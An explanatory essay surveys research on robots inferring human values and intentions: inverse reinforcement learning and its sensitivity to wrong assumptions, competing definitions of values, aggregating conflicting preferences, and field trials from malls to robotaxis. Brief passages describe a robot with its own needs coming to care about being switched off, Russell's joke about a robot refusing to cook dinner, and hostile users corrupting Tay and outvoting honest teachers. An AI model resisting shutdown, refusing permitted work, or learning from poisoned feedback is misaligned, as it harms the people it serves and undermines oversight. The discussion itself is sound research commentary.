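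People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation, and that a robot would need some too. Information about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that his cards are better. She acts the same way in both cases, but her reasoning would reveal what she wants if someone could observe it.

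The theorem shows that a robot needs some assumptions about people, but it doesn't show that they must be elaborate. Almost nobody believes that people generally do what is worst for them, and ruling this out removes the reversed explanation. It is harder to determine how accurate the remaining assumptions have to be.

### How far modest assumptions go

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the robot already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person plans nearly perfectly.

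One method uses a neural network as the planner, which predicts what the person will do from a map and its rewards. The method can train this network to match the person's behaviour, then search for the rewards that make its predictions fit. It trains the planner first when rewards are known; otherwise it starts with a planner trained on perfect behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

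The six simulated demonstrators were a perfect planner, the naive and sophisticated types, and a short-sighted, an overconfident and an underconfident planner. Each also had a version that made random slips. The robot received 8,000 demonstrations in small mazes, inferred the rewards and planned its own route. The table shows the share of the highest possible reward the robot obtained, averaged separately over the six demonstrators without slips and the six with them.

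| The robot's model of the demonstrator | Without random slips | With random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed noisily rational, neural planner | 75% | 85% |
| Assumed perfect, neural planner | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed perfect, exact planner | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the most reliable approach overall. But when the robot had neither the near-perfect starting point nor any known rewards, it obtained almost nothing, as expected from the impossibility argument.

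Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning demonstrators' biases was much smaller than the loss from using an imprecise neural planner. This is true when the demonstrators made no random slips. An exact planner then did best, even though it wrongly assumed that all six were perfect, but it did badly once they made slips. The 96% is also a sign that these mazes were a weak test of systematic bias. The robot only needed to know where the best location was, and a biased demonstrator often still reached it. A robot couldn't learn in this way from someone whose bias always keeps them from the best option, such as a person who wants to eat salad but eats doughnuts every day.

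Less encouragingly, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct rewards, although they had expected in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard methods cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true reward functions, and at 0.5 the two are almost unrelated. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

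Suppose a reward function gives someone 9,000 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 10,000 when they leave a minute later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the penalty counts as 9,000 on entry, so the bonus and penalty cancel out and don't affect behaviour. A robot that assumes 0.9 therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function includes them. If the person's discount factor is actually 0.91, the penalty counts as 9,100 on entry, and the net loss of 100 could be enough to keep the person out of the kitchen.

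A wrong β does no such harm once there is enough data, because it only rescales the values.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. They agreed that a small bias chosen to do the most damage can cause an arbitrarily large error. But under assumptions they considered reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worthwhile. They checked this on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate objected that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which IRL rarely has, and that its measure of distance can treat two reward functions as close even when they rank policies in opposite orders.

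The disagreement is largely about which reward functions the robot should consider. A delivery robot that considers only steps and close passes cannot represent a reward of 9,000 points for entering a kitchen, which no person would hold anyway. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates may avoid some of their negative results. But the restricted set must still contain the person's true reward function, and it may not if the robot considers only a few features.

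Some errors are also worse than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, a robot unaware of this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the robot's estimate shifts towards the opposite of the true reward. The paper suggests that designers who cannot avoid errors may be able to choose assumptions that fail less badly.

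A known bias can even help a robot learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A robot that knows about the optimism therefore learns more from the over-optimistic person than from the rational one.

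### Modelling biased people in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still model biases one at a time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer people's biases from their behaviour, taking into account what they pay attention to. According to the paper, IRL methods still assume that people choose optimally apart from some noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people who look further ahead in some situations than in others.

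Most earlier work on imperfect people assumed that how they act stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption to study someone who is still learning, and relies on weaker assumptions than noisy rationality. False beliefs remain difficult to handle. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an observer can only partly infer from an agent's behaviour how it believes the world works, which limits how well the observer can predict its actions in new conditions.

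*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the most direct recent answer on misspecification. It proves that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias, but with enough of them, a robot that uses the learned reward in a new setting does about as well as the demonstrator would. The proof applies only when a reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, so it does not cover the assistant, whose lunches are explained by a reward function that wrongly ranks doughnuts above salad.

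## What counts as a human value, and whose values count

Suppose a robot avoided all these errors and could predict what the care assistant would choose in any situation. It would predict that she eats a doughnut if she passes the shop, and that she sometimes takes a longer route to avoid it. Researchers around 2016 disagreed about whether this would amount to knowing her values.

### Behaviour as evidence

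Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, defined values as whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. Choices are evidence of these preferences, but a robot has to allow for people's limits. The Go champion Lee Sedol, for example, played moves that lost him a game against a computer, but he did not want to lose.

Russell counted far more than daily routines as behaviour. He told Wolchover (2015), in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that books, films and the web show how people act and how others react, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". The best argument for his position is that so much of this evidence already exists that nobody has to write down a complete list of values. He accepted that a machine might miss some values, but hoped to prove that a machine with the basics right could not do much harm.

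In an essay for Edge, Russell wrote that a robot with an English owner would learn that tea is always desirable. As in his coffee example, the robot would serve this preference without adopting it.

Russell also responds to the objection that people behave badly. A passport official may take bribes to pay for his children's schooling. In Russell's view, a robot that understood this would help him send his children to school, and would not take bribes itself. The robot might also help someone resist raiding the fridge at night, "if appropriate".

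It is hard to say when that would be appropriate. The assistant wants the doughnut and also wants to stop wanting doughnuts. Her choices are evidence of both desires but don't show which one the robot should serve.

### Values as ideas charged with feeling

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), a workshop paper for the artificial intelligence association AAAI, argued that preferences are the wrong thing to look for because they record which option someone picks but not why. In one psychological test, children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. A robot that relied on their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

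Preferences also give little guidance when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to any height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the Supreme Court limited how high this control extended. Landowners lost little and air travel became possible, but a robot could only work that out if it knew why people had wanted to control the air.

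Sotala proposed that values are mental concepts that have taken on positive or negative feelings because the situations they cover were rewarding or unpleasant in the past. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a state has high value if it tends to lead to reward, and a learning program lowers the value of states that lead to a bad one. Similarly, a person who is assaulted on a street may later feel fear at the thought of walking there.

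A robot using this definition would measure more than a person's choices, starting with what the person experiences as rewarding, such as food, company or a sense of independence. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes, including new ones. The robot would also check its own plans against the map. For example, it would rule out altering the person's brain to make them easier to please if the person would hate that idea.

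This would give emotion recognition a larger role. Detecting the man's feelings at breakfast would provide evidence about what he values, as well as about when to leave him alone. It might also help with the assistant, who could feel differently about being someone who eats doughnuts every day than about the doughnut in front of her.

The proposal had large gaps, and Sotala listed several of them. It was too vague to yield new testable predictions, and it did not fully explain why people act against their own higher aims. The brain also handles wanting and liking separately, so people can crave things they do not enjoy. Sotala focused on liking because it seemed closer to what matters to people, but called this a preliminary conjecture. The map would also reproduce any errors made by the emotion detectors of the time.

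Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023) later formalized one step, from an emotion to the value behind it, in *What Do You Care About*. In their logic, a person feels joy about an action if they believe that something they value is true now and was not true before the action. An observer who sees the joy and knows what the action changed can therefore infer what the person values.

An action often changes several things at once. If a man drops a full cup of coffee and looks distressed, he may care about the cup or the coffee. If he later drops an empty cup and doesn't mind, a robot can conclude that he cared about the coffee. Luo and colleagues treat each observation as an argument for or against a value, then calculate which arguments to accept, given the objections to them.

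This is a sensible way to work out what an emotion is about, but the paper is a short proposal without an experiment. It treats values as things a person either has or lacks, with no measure of how much they matter. The second inference also depends on noticing that an emotion is absent, so the robot would draw the wrong conclusion if its camera missed his distress over the empty cup.

### Norms that a reward function leaves out

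Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, objected that a robot that learns from what people do will also learn what they do wrong. They described a shopper who could buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and getting caught carries a penalty of 100. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 5 = 55. Stealing is worth more than buying whenever that chance is below about 30%, and a robot that used inverse reinforcement learning on such shoppers would learn to shoplift.

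Russell's reply was that the robot serves everyone, so the shopkeeper's wishes count too. But adding up the rewards gives the robot no reason to prefer paying to stealing, because the total is 60 either way. If the shopper pays, she gains 30 and the shopkeeper receives 30. If she steals the trinket and gets away with it, she gains 60 and the shopkeeper receives nothing. To prefer paying, the robot would have to count something else, such as the damage theft does to trust, or have a rule against stealing.

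Arnold and colleagues also gave an example of norms that IRL cannot capture, even from perfect behaviour. They stated it in abstract symbols, but a delivery robot can illustrate it. The robot moves between a kitchen, a corridor and a dining room, and has to follow two norms:

- After leaving the kitchen, go through the corridor to the dining room.
- After leaving the dining room, go into the corridor, but not straight back to the dining room.

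In the corridor, the right move alternates between going on to the dining room and returning to the kitchen. Suppose the robot's state records only which room it is in. Then for any reward function based on these states and the robot's actions, some optimal policy always makes the same move in the corridor, and so breaks one of the norms every second time. A reward function could make both moves equally good, but none can make alternating better than always making the same move.

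Arnold and colleagues accepted that adding the missing information to the state, such as whether the robot is carrying a tray, would work, but IRL doesn't identify which parts of the past matter. If the state includes the whole past, the robot never meets the same state twice and cannot generalise. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives the example of rent, where whether you have to pay today depends on whether you have already paid this month. The objection is therefore to the usual way of describing states, not to rewards in general. In 2018 other researchers introduced "reward machines", which give a reward function a small memory of relevant events.

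Another objection was that rewards don't explain actions. People judge an action partly by its intention, the reasons for it and what the person would have done in other circumstances. One person may call a nurse for someone in pain and another may hold their hand, but both are following the norm of caring for people who are suffering. A robot that has only a table of numerical rewards can't cite that norm to explain what it did, and its owner has no rule to correct when something goes wrong.

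Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which the robot would store norms as logical statements and maximise reward only among the actions that satisfy those norms as well as possible. It could learn new norms from spoken instructions or from examples of people following them. This would stop the robot from stealing even when theft would bring more reward, and someone could read the rule. But they acknowledged that learning norms from examples was still hard. Somebody would also have to decide which norms to include.

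### A robot with values of its own

Russell and his critics agreed that a robot's morality should come from people. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) starts instead from the robot's own body. The robot would have internal variables to keep within healthy limits, and simulated hormones, so that some things would be good or bad for it. It would then develop morally through contact with people, somewhat as a child does.

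In their main example, the robot sees one person hit another, who cries out. It learns to expect this reaction and lowers the value it gives to hitting, as if it had hit the person itself. It may also come to expect more violence from the attacker. To react well, it has to work out who caused the harm and what each person was trying to do. If it shares the victim's distress, it has a reason to step in.

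The robot's emotions would depend on the difference between what happens and what it expected. If it expects a scolding worth −3 and nobody scolds it, the difference is 0 − (−3) = +3, which Balkenius and colleagues call relief. They describe shame as the expectation of social punishment and pride as the expectation of praise.

The best argument for this approach is that the robot would recognise the situations its morality applies to, because it learned from them. A robot given the rule "do not harm people" still has to work out what harm looks like. But the method suits visible harm better than symbolic wrongs. Balkenius and colleagues admit that the robot might not learn why flying a flag upside down is terrible in some communities, and suggest that language could help later.

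Balkenius and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be poor models. In a classic experiment they cite, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more aggressive towards it afterwards. What the robot learned would depend on where it spent its "formative years". They claim only that their robot would act on what it thinks is right, which they distinguish from doing what is ultimately right.

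The approach also conflicts with Russell's principle that a robot should have no aims except to serve people. A robot that feels bad when its battery runs low has a reason to care about its own survival, and so perhaps about whether it gets switched off. The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment, and it doesn't show how the robot would weigh its own needs against those of the people around it.

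### Who decides

In April 2016 the writer Adam Elkus attacked Russell's programme in *How to Be Good*, an article in the online magazine Slate. Elkus (2016) argued that intelligent machines always reflect the communities they are part of, so the important question is "which humans ought to decide those values". A robot that cares for older people in Japan behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. Elkus also asked whether a machine that learned values from films would learn about race from *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. He objected that people who talk about trade-offs and value functions assume a machine should be a utilitarian, and he doubted that well-off Western scientists had the right to decide for everyone.

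In *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, Conn (2016) replied within a week for the Future of Life Institute, which funded some of Russell's research. She pointed out that Russell had said in a talk that January that values differ between individuals and cultures. A machine could also learn from all films, their reviews and how public reactions changed over time.

Conn was right that Elkus had misrepresented Russell, but her reply leaves his main question open. Reviewers in 1915 and 2015 disagreed about *The Birth of a Nation*, and a machine that reads both sets of reviews still has to decide whose judgement counts. Conn wrote that societies, officials, policymakers and the robot's owners, among others, would have to decide, but she did not say what should happen when they disagree.

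In another response, the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, the blogger Matt Scherer accused Elkus of attacking straw men but agreed with him about utilitarianism. Many religious people and strict individualists reject the idea of maximising total welfare, and Scherer noted that few of them attended conferences on AI safety.

### Two residents and one radio

People from the same culture can also disagree about values. Suppose Ruth and Omar share a care-home lounge where a robot controls the radio. Ruth loves loud music, and Omar wants silence. The table shows how much reward each person gets from an evening at each setting. For now, we assume that the robot has these numbers and that a point means as much to Ruth as to Omar.

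| | Loud | Soft | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A robot that maximises the average plays loud music every evening, and Omar gets nothing. If the residents take turns, the radio is loud one evening and off the next, so Ruth averages 5 and Omar 3. A robot that does the best it can for whoever is worse off plays soft music every evening, which gives them 4 each.

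Russell (2019) cites a result by the economist John Harsanyi that bears on this choice. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If people agree about how likely each outcome is, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, but the result does not determine the weights. In the lounge, loud music is best if Ruth's share of the weight is above 40%, silence if it is below a third, and soft music in between.

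No weights make taking turns the best choice. Playing soft music on five evenings out of six and loud music on the sixth would give Ruth the same average as taking turns, 5, and raise Omar's from 3 to 3.3. Yet people often take turns, perhaps because nobody has to measure how much each person cares and neither person gains by exaggerating.

The robot cannot settle this from behaviour, because it can't tell from someone's choices how large their values are unless it knows β. Omar's values could all be three times as large. The averages would then be 5 for loud, 8 for soft and 9 for off, so the robot would turn off the radio. It could instead rate each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, and soft music would then win by 0.53 to 0.50. But this assumes that the radio matters equally to both of them, which is what the robot needs to find out. Reading their emotions might not help either,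 since Ruth may show her feelings more.

The robot could watch how they settle the matter themselves. If Omar always leaves when Ruth turns up the volume, the robot might conclude that there is no conflict, although he may just be timid. If they take turns, the robot has to remember whose turn it was yesterday, as in the corridor example. Even then, it would learn only what they usually do, which may not be fair.

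Russell told Wolchover that machines could "err on the side of doing nothing" when values conflict, though he thought this might be difficult. In the lounge, doing nothing leaves the radio off, which is what Omar wants. In his 2017 talk, Russell said that weighing many people's preferences was probably the hardest part of the problem for an AI researcher. He joked about a household robot that refuses to cook dinner because people in South Sudan need it more.

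CIRL had only one human, and Russell (2017) still listed extending it to several people as a current topic that January. His 2019 slides list further problems. One is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gets so much pleasure from everything that maximising total pleasure means giving it everything. Another is malice, which Russell proposed to give no weight. If Ruth plays loud music partly to annoy Omar, that part of her reward would not count. But a robot can't tell just from seeing her turn up the volume whether she loves music or dislikes Omar.

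The slides also cite a 2018 result that, when people disagree about the future, an efficient policy gives more weight over time to those whose predictions prove correct. Everyone can accept this in advance because each expects to be right.

### Written principles and plural values in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now combine learned preferences with written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. This combination resembles the hybrid Arnold and colleagues proposed, but the models learn to follow the principles through training, which is less reliable than a logical constraint. The Model Spec resolves some conflicts by ranking OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and generally ranking those instructions above users' instructions.

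The companies write these documents, so Elkus's question about who decides still applies. Both have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec that respondents disagreed with.

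Learning preferences also involves a choice about weights, although developers may not notice it. In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that when people disagree, the usual way of pooling their comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. If Ruth and Omar always pick the setting they like better, they tie on every pair of settings. The model learns that all three settings are equally good, although neither Ruth nor Omar believes that.

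Research on pluralistic alignment tries to preserve such differences. A model might present several reasonable views, adopt the view of a particular group, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. In a 2025 study of 15,000 people in five countries, people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The researchers concluded that people cannot express many of their differences by choosing between such similar answers, and proposed having models deliberately produce different answers for people to compare.

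## What happened outside the laboratory

Researchers tested most of these methods on one volunteer at a time, in a room they controlled. By 2016 a few robots had also operated for days or weeks among people who were shopping, eating lunch or living in a care home. These robots usually inferred less about people than the laboratory systems did, and people often did the hardest part of the task for them.

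| Place | Length | People | What the robot inferred | What people did for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall in Japan | 25 days | About 100 groups a day; 235 individuals wore identity tags | Who it was talking to, from the tags | An operator recognised speech and handled unexpected situations |
| University cafeteria in California | About 3 months | 5 to 30 at a time | Where people were walking and how they would make way | An operator stayed within a few metres to stop it |
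| Care home in Vienna and offices in England (STRANDS) | 104 days in total | Residents, visitors and staff | When people would use its screen and which routes they usually walked | Passers-by pushed it free; engineers repaired it |
| Homes in Austria, Greece and Sweden (Hobbit) | 371 days in total | 18 people aged 75 or over | What spoken commands and gestures meant | Technicians dealt with faults |

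### Malls, an airport, a care home and Pepper

Takayuki Kanda's group at ATR, a Japanese research institute, built the mall robot to recommend shops and get to know people who came back. Of the 235 people with tags, 63 went shopping because of something it told them. Understanding speech was the ability the robot most needed, but it could not do this reliably in a noisy mall, so the operator did it instead. The trial also did not compare the robot with a human guide or good signage.

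The same institute found that robots had difficulty approaching people. Some shoppers did not notice the robot even when it spoke to them, and others were interested but unsure whether it was addressing them. A later version predicted where people would walk, chose one, and used its movements to show that it was coming to talk. It started significantly more conversations.

Children blocked the robot's path, insulted it, and sometimes kicked or punched it. Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, built a statistical model of when this happened, based on how long an encounter had lasted, how many people were around, and whether any were tall enough to be adults. The robot combined this model with a simulation of how nearby pedestrians would move to estimate the risk of abuse. If the risk was high, it moved somewhere with more adults, which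 reduced the abuse in a real mall.

This is one of the clearest field successes in predicting what people will do, and the robot did it without reading faces or inferring goals. In a companion study, researchers interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had abused the robot. Most were curious about its reactions or enjoyed the abuse, and about half thought it could perceive what they were doing. Adults can be hostile to robots too. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* mentions hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that travelled thousands of miles with the help of strangers before vandals, apparently adults, attacked it.

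The developers of SPENCER, a guide robot for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, had more ambitious social goals. They spent three years and €4.3 million on it, according to the University of Twente's *Robot Spencer accompanies first passengers at Schiphol airport*. Before a one-week pilot in late 2015, 50skyshades' *Amsterdam airport introduces robot guide to stop passengers missing flights* (2015) described plans for a fully autonomous robot that would not cut between members of a family. In the final demonstration the following spring, the robot scanned boarding passes and led selected passengers to their gates, according to Future Travel Experience's *Spencer project reaches milestone as socially aware robot guides KLM passengers* (2016).

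Parked luggage trolleys caused the robot more trouble than moving people did, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The robot found its position by comparing its surroundings with a map, and it could not predict how long a trolley would stay. The demonstration showed that the robot's parts could work together in a busy terminal, but it involved only a few chosen passengers, so it is weak evidence of how often the robot would misread people.

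The longest-running robots did simpler jobs. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, describe one robot that showed care-home residents the date and lunch menu, guided visitors and joined walking therapy, and another that checked fire doors in an office. The office robot ran for 28 days without expert help, which they believed was a record for an indoor robot with several jobs. It spent 51% of its permitted working hours performing tasks.

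Navigation took much of the effort. In the two 2015 deployments, the robots tried 2,288 times to recover from navigation failures, about once for every 30 metres travelled. Only 39% of these attempts succeeded, where success meant that the robot did not fail again within a minute or a metre. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a safety switch cut its motors, and it had to ask someone to push it clear.

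These long runs also let the robots learn people's routines. The care-home robot estimated how likely someone was to use its screen at each place and time. It mostly went where use was likely, but also tried places it was unsure about. The number of people who used the screen each day rose over the deployment, although there was no control group. The office robot recorded 42,850 walking paths and sorted them into typical routes. It tried to recognise a person's route from the first fifth of the walk. Its score on a combined measure of missed and mistaken identifications, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.29 after one week to 0.53 after five. If a path looked unusual, the robot approached the person and asked them to identify themselves with a card.

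The Japanese company SoftBank presented Pepper in 2014 as the first personal robot that could read emotions. The first 1,000 offered to Japanese consumers sold out in a minute in June 2015. There was little published evidence of how often Pepper judged emotions correctly in a shop or home, and recordings of acted emotion could not provide it. SoftBank reported that the number of visitors to a Californian electronics shop rose by 70% during a trial in 2016, but this measures curiosity about the robot rather than how well it understood people.

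In one mall trial, children quickly surrounded Pepper whenever adults were talking to it, and especially enjoyed tickling it and getting a high-five. Adults wanted to know what it was useful for, and spoke to it as they would to any machine with speech recognition. In 2018 an Edinburgh supermarket tried Pepper as a shop assistant. Every 15 minutes, it persuaded about two customers to taste a food sample, while a human colleague persuaded twelve. The shop removed it after a week. SoftBank stopped production of Pepper in 2020, after making about 27,000 units.

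### Why robots stop in crowds

To cross a crowded room, a robot can predict where each person will walk and then look for a gap. Nearly every study before 2010 used this method, according to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017). In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a failure of this method that they called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

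Predicting each walker more accurately does not stop the robot from freezing, because its model leaves out the effect of its own movement on other people. If three people walk side by side down a corridor towards the robot, a perfect prediction of where they would go in an empty corridor leaves no gap, but one of them will usually step aside.

Trautman and Krause therefore predicted everyone's paths together, with the robot as one more walker. The probability of a combination of paths is proportional to

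$$\prod_i P(\text{path}_i) \times \prod_{\text{pairs, moments}} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d/(2h^2)}\right)$$

The first part is how likely each path would be if the person were alone. The second reduces the probability whenever two walkers come close at the same moment. The distance between them is *d*, *h* sets how much space they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path from it.

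Suppose a woman walks towards the robot in a narrow aisle. On her own, she would go straight ahead 90% of the time and move to one side 10% of the time, so a robot that predicts her movement separately from its own predicts a collision if it goes on. If the second part of the formula is 0.02 when both go straight and 0.9 when she moves aside, the products are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that she will make way if the robot goes on is therefore 0.09 / (0.018 + 0.09), or about 83%.

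Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was avoiding the other.

| How the robot predicted people | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
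| Each person separately | 80 of 126 (63%) |
| Together, with mutual avoidance | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Together, with mutual avoidance and likely destinations | 21 of 108 (19%) |

The robot that predicted each person's movement separately often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but it could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A fourth planner drove straight ahead and slowed down for people. It was always safe, but it stopped moving forward when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

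The improvement is real but probably smaller than the threefold difference in the table, because the robot without the avoidance model happened to face dense crowds more often. Judging by its failure rates at each density, the best version would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of crowds, half the other robot's 63%. Trautman and colleagues also acknowledged that the operator's presence probably influenced the crowd. They attempted about 800 runs to collect 488, and tracked people with cameras on the ceiling. The conference paper reported that the robot performed about as well as human remote drivers at close to 1 person per square metre, but the journal version, also called *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowered that density to 0.8.

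People also have to notice a robot before they can make way for it. Diners hardly noticed the first version, a camera and laptop on a low base, so the researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat. Some people may also not want to make way. One diner realised the robot was turning to look for a clear path and kept stepping in front of it. The model assigns a low probability to such behaviour, as it would to that of the children in the mall.

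### Groups and the end of novelty

People in malls and airports often come in groups, and a robot must decide whose signals to follow. Suppose it is guiding a father and daughter and has to guess whether they want to go to the gate or a shop. The father's movement is four times as likely if the goal is the gate, and the daughter's is four times as likely if it is the shop. A robot that treats both as evidence about a single goal multiplies the odds of the gate by 4 and then divides them by 4, so it ends up as uncertain as it started, even though neither person is undecided. To avoid this, it has to estimate each person's goal separately and then decide what to do when the goals conflict.

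Groups also change how people behave. In a 2015 study of children with two robots, researchers trained programs to detect when a child was losing interest. A program trained on children in groups worked better on children who were alone than a program trained on children alone worked on groups. Most laboratory data at the time came from people on their own.

Behaviour also changes over time. In an early trial at a Japanese primary school, two robots spent 18 days near the classrooms of 228 pupils. Children crowded around them in the first week, but their interest fell sharply in the second. A robot that learned from the first week alone would infer that children who come near it want to play, when many only wanted to see what it was. Inference methods that assume that people's behaviour stays the same would treat the later loss of interest as noise or as a change in what the child values.

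The Hobbit trials, in which older people each lived with a robot for about three weeks, were among the few to study this at home. Users found the robot easier to deal with as it adapted to them, but they misinterpreted its actions in ways that the researchers thought only trials in real homes could reveal.

### Mistakes and hostile teachers

A robot that learns by trial and error deliberately tries actions whose results it does not know, so it makes mistakes. In 2016 Google researchers had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking up household objects from bins, making about 800,000 attempts over two months. Many attempts failed, but this mattered little because the arms were reaching into bins with nobody in the way. A household robot that performed 500 actions a day and experimented with 2% of them would carry out ten experiments a day around its owner.

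Robots can hurt people even when they are not experimenting. In July 2016 a security robot weighing about 136 kg knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a mall in Palo Alto, causing minor injuries. Its maker, Knightscope, said the robot had swerved to avoid him but he had then run backwards into its path. Toddlers are much less predictable than adults in a cafeteria about moving out of the way, and wrongly predicting what they will do can have much more serious consequences.

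Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016, showed another risk of learning from the public. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted the promise on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist and sexist insults, and Microsoft took it offline. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets two days after the launch.

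Microsoft had tested its chatbot Tay with various groups of users, and about 40 million people were already using XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China. Neither the tests nor the experience with XiaoIce prepared Microsoft for users who tried to make Tay misbehave. Tay provides only limited evidence about learning, because some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, and Microsoft never published enough detail to show how much Tay had learned.

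The danger is easier to see in methods that learn from praise and criticism. Griffith and colleagues' formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be correct. Suppose eight honest users label an insult bad and ten hostile users label it good. A program that assumes each label has an 80% chance of being correct calculates a 94% probability that the insult is good. With ten times as many users in the same proportions, that probability rises to almost 100%. The program therefore has to work out which teachers to trust.

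### What the laboratory left out

Trials like these were a small part of the evidence. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), a review of 20 research projects, found that researchers mainly tested their robots in realistic experimental set-ups, field experiments or test homes rather than as part of a care service. Most of the studies of reaching, teaching and emotion used short sessions with volunteers.

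A laboratory session with one participant removes many causes of failure. Nobody else gives the robot conflicting signals. The participant usually wants the experiment to work, and leaves before the novelty wears off. An experimenter can step in if something goes wrong. Laboratory accuracy is therefore probably closer to the best a method can do than to what it would achieve in a home. Mistakes also add up. A program that is right 95% of the time makes about one mistake in a session with 20 judgements, but about 70 a week in a home where it makes 200 judgements a day.

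The field trials took place in realistic settings but seldom recorded what people wanted or felt. Hawes and colleagues measured running time and distance, and had yet to publish most of their evaluation of how well the robots served people. Kanda's group counted shopping trips. These figures show whether a robot could keep working and whether people used it, but not how often it understood them.

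### Taxis, warehouses and homes in 2025 and 2026

Robot taxis now have far more contact with the public than any robot did in 2016. In February 2026 the American company Waymo had about 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). About 70 people were on duty at any time to help the cars remotely, or one for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of these staff were in the Philippines.

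Waymo says that its remote assistance workers answer the car's questions and do not drive it. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff in the United States can tell a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), considers the distinction evasive. He argues that all robot taxis have remote drivers of some kind, and that the car and the helper should be judged on whether they are safe together.

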